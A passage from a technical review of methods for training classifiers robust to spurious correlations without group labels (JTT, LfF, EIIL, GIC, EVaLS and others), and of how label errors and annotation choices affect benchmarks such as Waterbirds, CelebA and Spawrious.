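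These experiments support the claim that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. But LfF relies on the converse, that the easier feature is the spurious one. The table rows where color or corruption is the label are counterexamples, because the easier feature is the one the designer wants.

When the assumption holds, LfF can outperform group DRO, even though group DRO is given the true group labels. With 99.5% of the colored digits following the correlation, LfF raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%, compared with 59.7% for group DRO.

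### When the easier feature is the right one

A network that learns the core feature first makes few mistakes when labels are clean, so there is little to reweight. But if the labels are noisy, reweighting its mistakes can do real damage. For example, in the training data shared by CMNIST and MCOLOR, shape matches the label in 75% of images and color in 85%.

Suppose that the first network goes by color. Its errors are the 15% of images in which color and label disagree. In three quarters of those errors, shape matches the label. If each error counts w times, then among images where shape and color conflict, the label follows shape in a share

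$$\frac{0.1125\,w}{0.1125\,w + 0.2125}$$

of the weighted data. This is 35% without reweighting and 73% with a weight of 5. Any weight above 1.9 makes shape the better guide, so the second network switches from color to shape.

The switch is correct for CMNIST, where an ideal network that classifies by shape gets 75% of the test images right. In MCOLOR, the same network gets only 10% right, because color is the invariant feature and the first network's errors are mislabeled examples.

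### Mislabeled examples

Wrong labels can also ruin the method when the first network does rely on the spurious feature. Suppose that 10% of the Waterbirds training labels are wrong at random, and that the first network goes by background alone. Its error set then contains:

- about 216 minority pictures with correct labels (the other 24 have wrong labels that happen to agree with the background)
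- about 456 majority pictures with wrong labels

Two thirds of the examples that get extra weight are mislabeled. Of the 3,498 landbirds on land, about 350 (10%) are now labeled "waterbird", and all of them are in the error set. If each counts 20 times, they outweigh the 3,148 correctly labeled ones by more than two to one, and the second network learns to label landbirds on land as waterbirds. This happens at any weight above 9, or above 4 if 20% of the labels are wrong.

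Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, found that on benchmarks such as Waterbirds and CelebA, 10% label noise can be enough to impair methods that emphasize high-loss examples. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) also found that Just Train Twice did poorly on MultiNLI when even a small share of labels were randomly changed.

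Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that last-layer retraining has the same weakness if it selects examples by their loss. They also found that a method that tries to correct the labels before retraining the last layer did much worse when the wrong labels were concentrated in minority groups.

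Oh and colleagues propose to select examples by the network's uncertainty instead of its loss. A mislabeled landbird on land has a high loss, but the network is still confident that it's a landbird. Uncertainty depends on the picture, not its recorded label, so in principle it can separate this picture from a real exception. They prove for a simple linear model that wrong labels are more common among high-loss examples than in the data as a whole, but not among the most uncertain examples.

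This method works only if the network hasn't memorized the wrong labels and isn't overconfident, so Oh and colleagues add several safeguards to its training. The method also doesn't distinguish exceptions from pictures that are hard for another reason, such as a bird half hidden by reeds.

Jo and colleagues give more weight to training examples that resemble minority examples from a validation set, without using the network's mistakes. The validation set needs both group labels and clean class labels.

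### Environment inference

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use a trained network to divide the data into artificial environments. Their method, EIIL, starts with a reference network Φ̃, usually one trained with ERM. It then gives each example i a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e, and chooses these probabilities to maximize

$$\big\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, \tilde R^e(w\cdot\tilde\Phi,\, q) \big\|, \qquad \tilde R^e(\tilde\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\, \ell\big(\tilde\Phi(x_i), y_i\big).$$

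This is essentially the penalty from invariant risk minimization (IRM). IRM trains a network to keep the penalty small across fixed environments, while EIIL fixes the reference network and searches for the environments in which that network's predictions are least stable. A new network then trains on the inferred environments with IRM or group DRO.

If the reference network uses only the background, it looks least stable when the pictures whose background agrees with the label are in one environment and the exceptions are in the other. The background always predicts the right label in the first environment and the wrong one in the second, so a method that selects for stable features will exclude it.

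This contrast is much stronger than the one in CMNIST's own environments, where color matches the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Creager and colleagues say this is why IRM did better on CMNIST with inferred environments than with the true ones.

The method assumes that the reference network relies on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the network uses a mixture of features. If the network relies on a core feature and some labels are wrong, the division separates correctly labeled examples from mislabeled ones, and the new network learns to avoid the core feature, as happened on MCOLOR.

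### Two tests for inferred groups

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions that inferred groups must meet for a method like IRM to remove spurious features. The paper assumes that the core and spurious features are independent given the label.

The first condition is label balance, which requires each label to be equally common in every group:

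$$\frac{P(Y=y \mid g)}{P(Y=y' \mid g)} = \frac{P(Y=y \mid g')}{P(Y=y' \mid g')}.$$

Even a core feature can look unstable if the balance of labels differs between the inferred groups. Suppose that a core feature matches the label 75% of the time whichever the label is, and that label 1 is three times as common as label 0 in one group and a third as common in the other. When the feature points to label 1, it is right 90% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. The difference in label balance was even larger on MultiNLI, where the ratio of one label to the other was 2.87 in one of the two groups that EIIL inferred and 0.17 in the other.

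The other condition, falsity exposure, concerns anything that a network could compute from the spurious features. Call such a quantity h(X_s). If its relation to the label is the same in every group, it must have no relation to the label at all:

$$P(Y \mid h(X_s), g) = P(Y \mid h(X_s), g') \ \text{ for all } g, g' \quad \Longrightarrow \quad P(Y \mid h(X_s)) = P(Y).$$

Otherwise the groups fail to expose a spurious feature, and an invariant method will treat it as a core feature.

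Chen and colleagues prove that a division into majority and minority examples can violate falsity exposure when there are two spurious features. Suppose that both labels are equally common in 1,000 bird pictures, that the background matches the label in 900 of them, and that the sharpness of the picture matches it in 800, independently of the background once the label is known. A network that uses both features will go with the background whenever they conflict, since the background is more reliable. Its errors are therefore the 100 pictures with an unusual background:

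| Inferred group | Pictures | Background matches the label | Sharpness matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 900 (100%) | 720 (80%) |
| Minority | 100 | 0 (0%) | 80 (80%) |

Sharpness is equally reliable in both groups, so IRM rejects the background and keeps sharpness.

One experiment used a set of digits with two spurious features, a color and a patch. An ideal network would reach 75% accuracy on the test images. Even with a perfect division into majority and minority groups, IRM reached only 50.7%, about the same as ERM's 50.6%.

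Their own method, SCILL, divides the examples more finely, until the reference network's prediction gives almost no information about the label within each group. It then weights the examples to balance the labels. With IRM, this raised accuracy to 62.5%. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that shortcuts such as word overlap fail, SCILL reached 69.1%, compared with 65.4% for EIIL.

SCILL provably removes spurious features completely if the reference network uses only those features, so somebody still has to supply such a network. For the sentence pairs, the reference network used hand-crafted syntactic features, which people had already chosen to distrust.

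### Comparing two datasets

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, rely on a second dataset instead of a network's mistakes. In this comparison set, the groups must occur in different proportions from those in the training data. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier to predict an unknown spurious attribute ŷₛ by maximizing

$$I(y;\, \hat y_s) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big( P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat y_s) \,\big\|\, P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat y_s) \big).$$

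The first term is the mutual information between the attribute and the label in the training data. KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is large here if the attribute's relation to the label differs between the two datasets. The classifier is therefore trained to find an attribute that predicts the label in the training data but predicts it less well, or differently, in the comparison data. Combining the classifier's output with the label gives the inferred groups.

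Suppose the two bird types are equally common, the background matches the label in 95% of training pictures, and the background and label are unrelated in the comparison set. Bird type provides 1 bit of information about the label, and its relation to the label doesn't change between the sets, so it scores 1. The background provides 0.71 bits, and its relation to the label changes by 0.71 bits, so it scores 0.71 + 0.71γ. GIC picks the background if γ is above 0.4.

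If the background instead matches the label in 90% of the comparison pictures, the change amounts to only 0.024 bits, and γ has to be about 12. The right γ depends on how much the spurious correlation changes, which nobody knows in advance.

GIC assumes that only spurious relations change between the datasets, the same assumption IRM makes about known environments. Recording which dataset each example came from is a kind of environment label. Han and Zou say that obtaining the comparison data requires no assumptions, since it can be a validation set, unlabeled test data, or an unevenly resampled version of the training data.

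A resampling rule based only on the inputs and labels adds no information to them, so by Lin and colleagues' theorem it can't show in general which features are spurious. The Waterbirds validation set does add information, but only because its builders already knew that the background was the spurious attribute and balanced the set by background.

### Group labels in the validation data

Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings. For Just Train Twice, these settings include the stopping time T, the weight λ, the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters. Researchers try many combinations and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

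*Just Train Twice* measures how much this contributes by choosing the settings based on average accuracy instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set. CVaR DRO repeatedly focuses on the examples that currently have the highest loss.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned without group labels | Waterbirds, tuned with them | CelebA, tuned without group labels | CelebA, tuned with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
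| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without group labels for tuning, all three methods did worse than ERM did with them (72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA). On these benchmarks, tuning with group labels helped more than using any of the three methods.

One reason is that tuning for average accuracy favors longer training and weaker penalties, which let a network memorize the exceptions. Results are particularly sensitive to when training stops. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs, but lower with shorter or longer training because the error set became less informative.

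The number of labels can be small. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 pictures, although it fell to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 pictures were enough. But somebody still had to name the attribute, and a different attribute could have led to different settings.

Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on the data used to choose settings, in tests on their digit dataset with two spurious features. EIIL with IRM had a test accuracy of 50.6% when they chose the settings using ordinary validation data, and 63.6% when they used data from the test distribution, in which the spurious correlations had changed.

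### Choosing settings without group labels

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, use inferred environments to choose the settings as well. Their method, EVaLS, starts from a network trained with ERM and splits the validation data at random into two parts:

1. From one part, it takes the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest loss in each class. These stand in for the minority and majority groups.
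2. It retrains the network's last layer on them.
3. It uses EIIL to divide the other part into two environments, and splits each of these by label.
4. It repeats the retraining with different values of k and other settings, and keeps the version with the highest accuracy in its worst environment.

They compared EVaLS with a version that uses true group labels in the last step. UrbanCars, one of the datasets, has two spurious attributes.

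| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% |
| EVaLS, no group labels | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| EVaLS, group labels for choosing settings | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |

Removing the group labels changed the result by less than 1.5 points on all three datasets, so they aren't always necessary for tuning. CelebA is better evidence for this than Waterbirds, because the Waterbirds validation set is balanced by background and EVaLS retrains the last layer on part of it.

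EVaLS can also help with unrecorded attributes. Ghaznavi and colleagues tested it on data with two spurious attributes, only one of which they recorded. EVaLS did better across all the true groups than a version whose settings they chose using the recorded attribute. Last-layer retraining with group labels from that attribute did worst.

The method depends on EIIL finding environments in which the groups are distributed differently. On datasets with strong spurious correlations, a minority group's share of its class differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between the two inferred environments. The difference was 0.8 points for the rarer class in CivilComments and between 1 and 2 points for two of the three classes in MultiNLI. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore treat both datasets as outside the method's scope. A user without group labels would need another way to tell whether a new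 dataset is suitable.

The EVaLS paper also describes its results as consistent with Lin and colleagues' theorem, because the method doesn't identify spurious attributes. It corrects a trained network's reliance on shortcuts, and assumes that the examples with the highest loss are the ones the shortcuts get wrong. Mislabeled examples would violate this assumption too.

### Blurring the pictures

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) avoids choosing a stopping time by using a fully trained network, whose loss is close to zero in every group. Kumar hypothesizes that the network uses a shared rule for majority pictures but has to memorize the exceptions one by one, which makes its answers for them more fragile. The method therefore blurs each training picture and marks it if the network's answer changes.

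On Waterbirds, this marked 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. The last two are the majority groups, and they are so large that they still made up 293 of the 462 marked pictures.

Kumar then trained a new network in which the marked and unmarked pictures of each class carried equal weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the weights came from true group labels. The method recovered about 80% of the improvement from using true labels.

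Kumar used no group labels for detection and tried only one blur size, about a tenth of the picture's width. Kumar used the same learning rate and training length for all three networks but doesn't explain how they were chosen. The result is preliminary because it comes from a single run on a single dataset.

Choosing blur may also rely on some knowledge of the spurious feature. Blur removes fine details, such as the shape of a bill, but preserves the broad colors of a forest or a lake. A network that had properly learned to recognize waterbirds on land might change its answer because the blur hid the bird. If the spurious feature were a small metal token on an X-ray, blurring could erase the token and change the answers for majority pictures instead. The method would presumably also mark many mislabeled pictures, since a network has to memorize those too.

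### Clustering heat maps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) examines how a network reaches its answers by computing a heat map for each picture and grouping similar maps into clusters. If a network recognizes some horses by their shape and others by a copyright tag in the corner, these pictures should fall into different clusters. A person must still decide which clusters reflect a spurious feature, but can then label all the pictures in a cluster at once.

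Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several correction methods with true group labels and again with labels from SpRAy. They deliberately used little data and very strong spurious correlations. In these tests, SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or the minority groups were very small.

Both problems are to be expected. Heat maps can't single out a feature that has no location of its own, such as an object's size, and a handful of exceptions may be too few to form a separate cluster.

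Delzer and Bender also kept the spurious correlation in the validation data, as would normally happen in practice, and found that choosing settings became unreliable even with true group labels. If a minority group has five validation pictures, getting one more picture wrong lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points, while Just Train Twice and group DRO differ by less than five points on Waterbirds.

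## What do benchmark scores show when the benchmark's author decides relevance?

Researchers compare methods such as Just Train Twice and group DRO by their worst-group accuracy on a few shared benchmark datasets. A benchmark's creator decides which attribute counts as spurious, and then needs to know its value for every example. The creator can either build examples with known values or collect natural examples and have somebody annotate them.

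### Building the examples

Waterbirds is a constructed benchmark because its pictures are composites. Spawrious, a later constructed benchmark, consists of generated pictures of dogs. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) gave an image generator prompts that named one of four breeds and one of six backgrounds, and varied the fur, pose and time of day. A captioning model then described each picture, and the researchers discarded those whose captions lacked important words such as "dog", leaving 152,064 pictures.

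In the easiest version, 97% of the bulldogs in one training environment are in a desert and 3% are on a beach, compared with 87% and 13% in the other environment. Each of the other breeds has its own usual background, and all four breeds also appear on the beach. In the test set, every bulldog is on dirt, the labradors' usual background in training, so a classifier that used only the background would get every test picture wrong. Other versions link a pair of breeds to a pair of backgrounds, so no background is linked to a single breed.

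This gives the researchers exact control over the correlation. But the labels record what the prompt specified, and a caption that mentions a dog doesn't confirm its breed.

Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how well ERM did and offer no theoretical reason for the differences. With a small pretrained network, ERM's accuracy was 72.2% on the easiest version with one background per breed and 47.0% on the hardest version with paired backgrounds, where the best of the six methods reached 58.3%. ERM's disadvantage might be smaller on combinations of breed and background chosen without looking at its scores.

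A benchmark's author can also decide how easy the spurious feature is to learn. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, made two versions of a dataset called SpuCoSun, one with a spurious feature that networks learn early in training and one with a feature that they learn later. These are the worst-group accuracies:

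| Method | Feature learned early | Feature learned later |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Balancing the true groups | 64.4% | 69.9% |

They conclude that methods that infer groups have more trouble with features learned later. This was true of Just Train Twice, but EIIL did slightly better with the later feature. Waterbirds and CelebA both have spurious features that networks learn very early, which suits methods that look for early mistakes.

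### Annotating natural examples

CelebA, CheXpert and CivilComments contain real photographs, X-rays and comments, so their correlations occur outside the laboratory. The spurious attribute comes from annotations, and different researchers can choose different attributes for the same data. Nadir and colleagues used CheXpert to detect collapsed lungs, with medical devices as the spurious attribute. In another version, the task is to detect any abnormal finding, and the spurious attributes are the patient's race and gender. A classifier could do well on one version and badly on the other.

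### Do benchmarks agree on which methods are best?

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined eight established benchmarks and 22 methods. They started with worst-group accuracies that other researchers had published. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of photographs with attributes such as grass, water and dim light, were negatively correlated. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

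The published scores had a standard deviation of 6.2 points on Waterbirds, where the average was 78.4%, and 5.8 points on NICO++, where the average was 37.8%. A benchmark can give a meaningless ranking if every method scores about the same, but these scores varied too much for that to be the cause here.

Bell and colleagues then ran the methods themselves to test each benchmark against three requirements:

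- **ERM failure:** ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

The last requirement needs a measure of similarity. Mutual information between the attribute and the label is unsuitable because it doesn't depend on what a network can learn. If somebody replaced every Waterbirds background with random noise, the recorded attribute would still predict the label, but no network could use the attribute.

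### The statistic K

Bell and colleagues therefore train the same type of network twice. One network, M_ERM, gets ordinary training. For the other, M_RW, they reweight the examples by group size. They then compare how much probability the two networks assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}} \mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}}, M_{RW})}{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}} \mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}}, M_{ERM})}.$$

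A high K means that discouraging the network from using the spurious feature helps the worst group a lot, so the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty. A K near zero means it makes little difference, and a negative K means reweighting made things worse. The size of the published values suggests they are averages per example. If so, and if the logarithm is natural, Waterbirds' K of 1.32 means the reweighted network typically gives the right label about 3.7 times as much probability, for example 75% instead of 20%.

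The statistic behaved sensibly in most checks. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds, fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, and rose when they added noise to the birds. These are the results of their own runs. The two columns of spreads are standard deviations in percentage points:

| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM's accuracy across groups | Spread of worst-group accuracy across methods | Convergent validity |
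|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| CMNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
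| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

The last column shows how quickly a benchmark's agreement with the others falls as the difference in K grows. Bell and colleagues reject ImageNetBG because it fails all three requirements, and MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants because they fail convergent validity.

Some of these verdicts are less secure than they appear in the table. Citybirds is Waterbirds with city and country backgrounds. The two share their birds and group sizes, so they would probably agree even if K measured nothing, which helps both get the highest convergent validity. The verdict on MultiNLI must depend on comparisons with image benchmarks, because CivilComments is the only other text dataset. But Bell and colleagues say elsewhere that K can't be compared between image and text networks.

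ImageNetBG has no background labels in this collection, so the groups are its nine classes. Similar scores across classes therefore don't show that networks ignore the background. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier result in which a standard network's accuracy on these classes fell from 96.3% to 75.6% when each object appeared on a random background.

Bell and colleagues made Animals vs. Plants as a control, with the continent where each photograph was taken as the attribute. A simple classifier couldn't tell Asia from Europe in these pictures, yet ERM's accuracy varied by 6.47 points across the groups. This is probably partly because the group sizes match those in Waterbirds, which makes one label much rarer than the other. Lynch and colleagues cite evidence that balancing the labels removes most of the difficulty of Waterbirds and CelebA. If so, part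 of a low worst-group score reflects rare labels, not the spurious feature.

K also needs attribute labels to find the worst group and to set the weights. It was worse at detecting the spurious correlation when Bell and colleagues randomly changed some of the labels.

None of the three requirements tests whether the attribute is irrelevant. Suppose somebody made a version of CivilComments with insults as the spurious attribute. ERM would probably do badly on toxic comments that contain no insults, and methods that reweight the groups would do better. The benchmark could meet every requirement and have a high K even though insults are a core feature of toxicity.

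### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest calculating K for a new dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the nearest K, and using the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this on eight datasets and compared it with choosing the method that had the best average over many benchmarks. Choosing by the nearest benchmark gave the best result for five of the eight, including a tie on NICO++.

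The margins are mostly small, but on MetaShift the recommended method scored 72.3%, compared with 80.0% for the method with the best average over valid benchmarks. Across all eight datasets, the average score was 71.8% when the method was chosen by the nearest benchmark, 72.3% when it was chosen by the average over valid benchmarks, and 71.5% when it was chosen by the average over all benchmarks. The evidence is therefore slightly better for leaving out invalid benchmarks than for matching K, though neither makes much difference.

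CelebA meets all three requirements and has the highest K, but Bell and colleagues firmly oppose using it as a benchmark. They think its gender attribute, a binary judgment made by an outside annotator, reinforces harmful views of gender.

### Two tests of the same feature

Two benchmarks can disagree even when they test the same feature. Joshi and colleagues separated necessary features from irrelevant ones. They trained language models on MultiNLI and tested whether the models relied on word overlap as a sign of entailment.

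One test was HANS, for which researchers wrote sentence pairs where every word of the second sentence is in the first. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" is paired with "The doctor paid the actor", which it doesn't imply. The other test used ordinary MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the words in the second sentence are also in the first.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MultiNLI, entailment | MultiNLI, non-entailment |
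|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large seems to rely heavily on overlap when tested on HANS, where the gap between the two kinds of pair is 43.7 points. On MultiNLI, the gap is 3.5 points.

Joshi and colleagues attribute this to HANS also testing grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice and the effect of "probably". Testing something extra is hard to avoid when a feature is necessary for the label. A tester can replace a film's title in a review without changing the right answer, but changing the word overlap between two sentences may change it. The tester therefore has to keep the overlap and change something else, and a model may fail because of that other change.

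The MultiNLI result could also be too favorable. When two natural sentences share nearly all their words but contradict each other, they often differ by a word like "not", which is a well-known shortcut in this dataset. A model could therefore pass the test for the word-overlap shortcut by relying on negation words.

### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

Anyone who relies on benchmark scores also assumes that the labels are right. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that Waterbirds labels some landbirds as waterbirds, which they attribute to similar species names. They also found that some background photographs already contained birds, so an image of a landbird might also show a waterbird such as a duck.

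After they corrected the labels and removed the pictures with extra birds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 80.8%, compared with the 60% Sagawa and colleagues reported. The corrections probably account for only part of this difference, because ERM's score varies widely between experiments even on the uncorrected data.

A later benchmark suggests which species may be affected. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) publishes a list of labels for CUB's 200 species that classifies the eastern towhee, western meadowlark and western wood pewee as waterbirds, although all three are landbirds. The rule for Waterbirds, as *Just Train Twice* gives it, counts terns as waterbirds, so the likely cause is a computer search for "tern" in the species names, which also matches "eastern" and "western".

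If Waterbirds has the same three errors, they affect enough pictures to matter. CUB has about 59 pictures per species, or about 177 for the three species, and about 87 of these would be in the test set. Half of those would have land backgrounds, so about 43 landbirds would be labeled as waterbirds on land.

The size of that group follows from the validation set. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) lists groups of 467, 466, 133 and 133 pictures. It calls them test groups, but they add up to 1,199, which fits the validation set and not the 5,794 test pictures. In the same proportions, the test set has about 640 waterbirds on land. If 43 of them are really landbirds, a classifier that names every bird correctly gets

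$$1 - \frac{43}{640} \approx 93\%$$

in that group. The best score for last-layer retraining was 92.9%.

But a trained network could score above 93% by learning to call a meadowlark a waterbird, since the same species would also be mislabeled in the training set. A small improvement near this level may therefore come from learning the labeling errors rather than from recognizing birds better.

CUB also has random mistakes. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) cites an audit that found about 4% of its species labels to be wrong. Many of these mistakes are presumably mix-ups between two species of gull or two species of sparrow, which don't affect the label in Waterbirds.

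### How errors limit worst-group accuracy

In general, if m of the n test examples in a group have the wrong label, a classifier that is always right can score at most (n − m)/n in that group. Errors matter most in small groups:

| Test group size | 1 wrong label | 3 wrong labels | 10 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 96.3% | 88.9% | 63.0% |
| 133 | 99.2% | 97.7% | 92.5% |
| 640 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.4% |

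The smallest of these sizes is that of the ISIC test group of malignant lesions with rulers.

Small groups also tend to pick up mislabeled examples from large ones. Suppose a test set has 7,500 dark-haired men and 150 blond men, and annotators get hair color wrong 1% of the time. They then record about 75 dark-haired men as blond, and one or two blond men as dark-haired. About a third of the men recorded as blond are mislabeled, so a perfect classifier scores about 66% on this group.

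Unlike wrong labels, which can make a good classifier look bad, wrong attributes can make a bad one look better. Suppose a dataset has 2,500 blond women and 150 blond men, all with the correct hair color, but annotators record the wrong gender for 1% of each group. About 25 women are then counted as men. If a classifier recognizes blond hair in 40% of the men and 95% of the women, its measured accuracy on blond men is about 48% instead of 40%.

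Even in a constructed benchmark, the attribute labels can be doubtful. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) shows Waterbirds images whose "water" backgrounds are mostly plants or sand, and others whose "land" backgrounds contain a lot of water. The background label comes from the category of the original photograph, and a photograph categorized as a lake may show mainly the shore.

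Wrong labels are hard to find because they resemble genuine exceptions. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), which presents a clustering method for discovering groups, explains that real subgroups become hard to distinguish from errors once the errors outnumber the smallest subgroup. In Waterbirds, the smallest subgroup is about 1% of the training data.

Experts can check the labels directly. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, asked 20 specialists to examine 13,450 ImageNet validation pictures of wild animals, and 12.3% turned out to have the wrong label. The error rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. Of the 50 pictures labeled "black-footed ferret", an endangered wild species, 48 were mislabeled, and almost all of them showed domestic ferrets inside houses.

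This case also shows how wrong labels can confuse judgments of relevance. The living room is good evidence that the animal is a pet, but someone going by the class name would call it a spurious feature, since the named species lives in the wild. A classifier that correctly rejected the 48 pictures would score 4% on this class.

### Tests made from a model's mistakes

Some benchmarks keep only the examples that existing models get wrong, which can greatly increase the share of wrong labels. Wang and colleagues filtered examples this way in WATERBIRD-EDIT, a test of methods for correcting individual answers in vision-language models. They used original CUB photographs instead of composites, and a vision-language model judged whether each background contained water. They then kept photographs that two models had misclassified according to the species labels.

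A model that correctly calls a meadowlark a landbird counts as wrong on this list. If both models classified every picture of the three mislabeled species correctly, those 177 pictures would make up 1.5% of CUB but 16% of the 1,136 pictures the researchers kept. On those pictures, the editing methods would then be used to correct answers that were already right.

The selection also reversed the spurious correlation in Waterbirds, so that water backgrounds predicted landbirds. Of the 208 waterbird pictures used for editing in the main test, 190 had land backgrounds, and of the 125 pictures with water backgrounds, 107 showed landbirds. A model retrained directly on these corrections was 80.6% accurate on new pictures of waterbirds on land but only 60.9% accurate on waterbirds on water.

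Some of the questions in WATERBIRD-EDIT ask whether the bird lives mainly in aquatic environments. The list classifies all five kingfisher species as landbirds, following the rule in Waterbirds that only seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds. But a person who knows that many kingfishers catch fish could reasonably answer yes.

### Shortcuts nobody labeled

Low accuracy in a group doesn't show which feature a network used. A network that fails on blond men in CelebA may rely on faces, but it could also associate the label "blond" with long hair. Either would lower its accuracy on blond men. To tell which it was, somebody would have to record hair length and compare the network's accuracy on blond men with long hair and blond men with short hair.

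The extra birds in Waterbirds cause a similar confusion. If a network classifies a picture of a sparrow as "waterbird" because there is a duck on the lake behind the sparrow, the benchmark counts this as reliance on the background, even though the network has recognized a waterbird that the label doesn't describe.

An unrecorded shortcut can also reverse the ranking of two networks. If blur matched the label 90% of the time in every Waterbirds group, as in the earlier example, a network that relied only on blur would rank above one that reached 85% accuracy by recognizing the bird. UrbanCars records a second spurious attribute, but that still can't reveal a third.

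Researchers can now also state the intended rule in words. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which uses Waterbirds and Spawrious, prompts a vision-language model for the type of bird or breed of dog and adds "Ignore the background for your answer". A good score then shows that the model can follow the instruction, not that it would have ignored the background without being told to. The instruction also covers only the shortcut that the benchmark's author already knew about.
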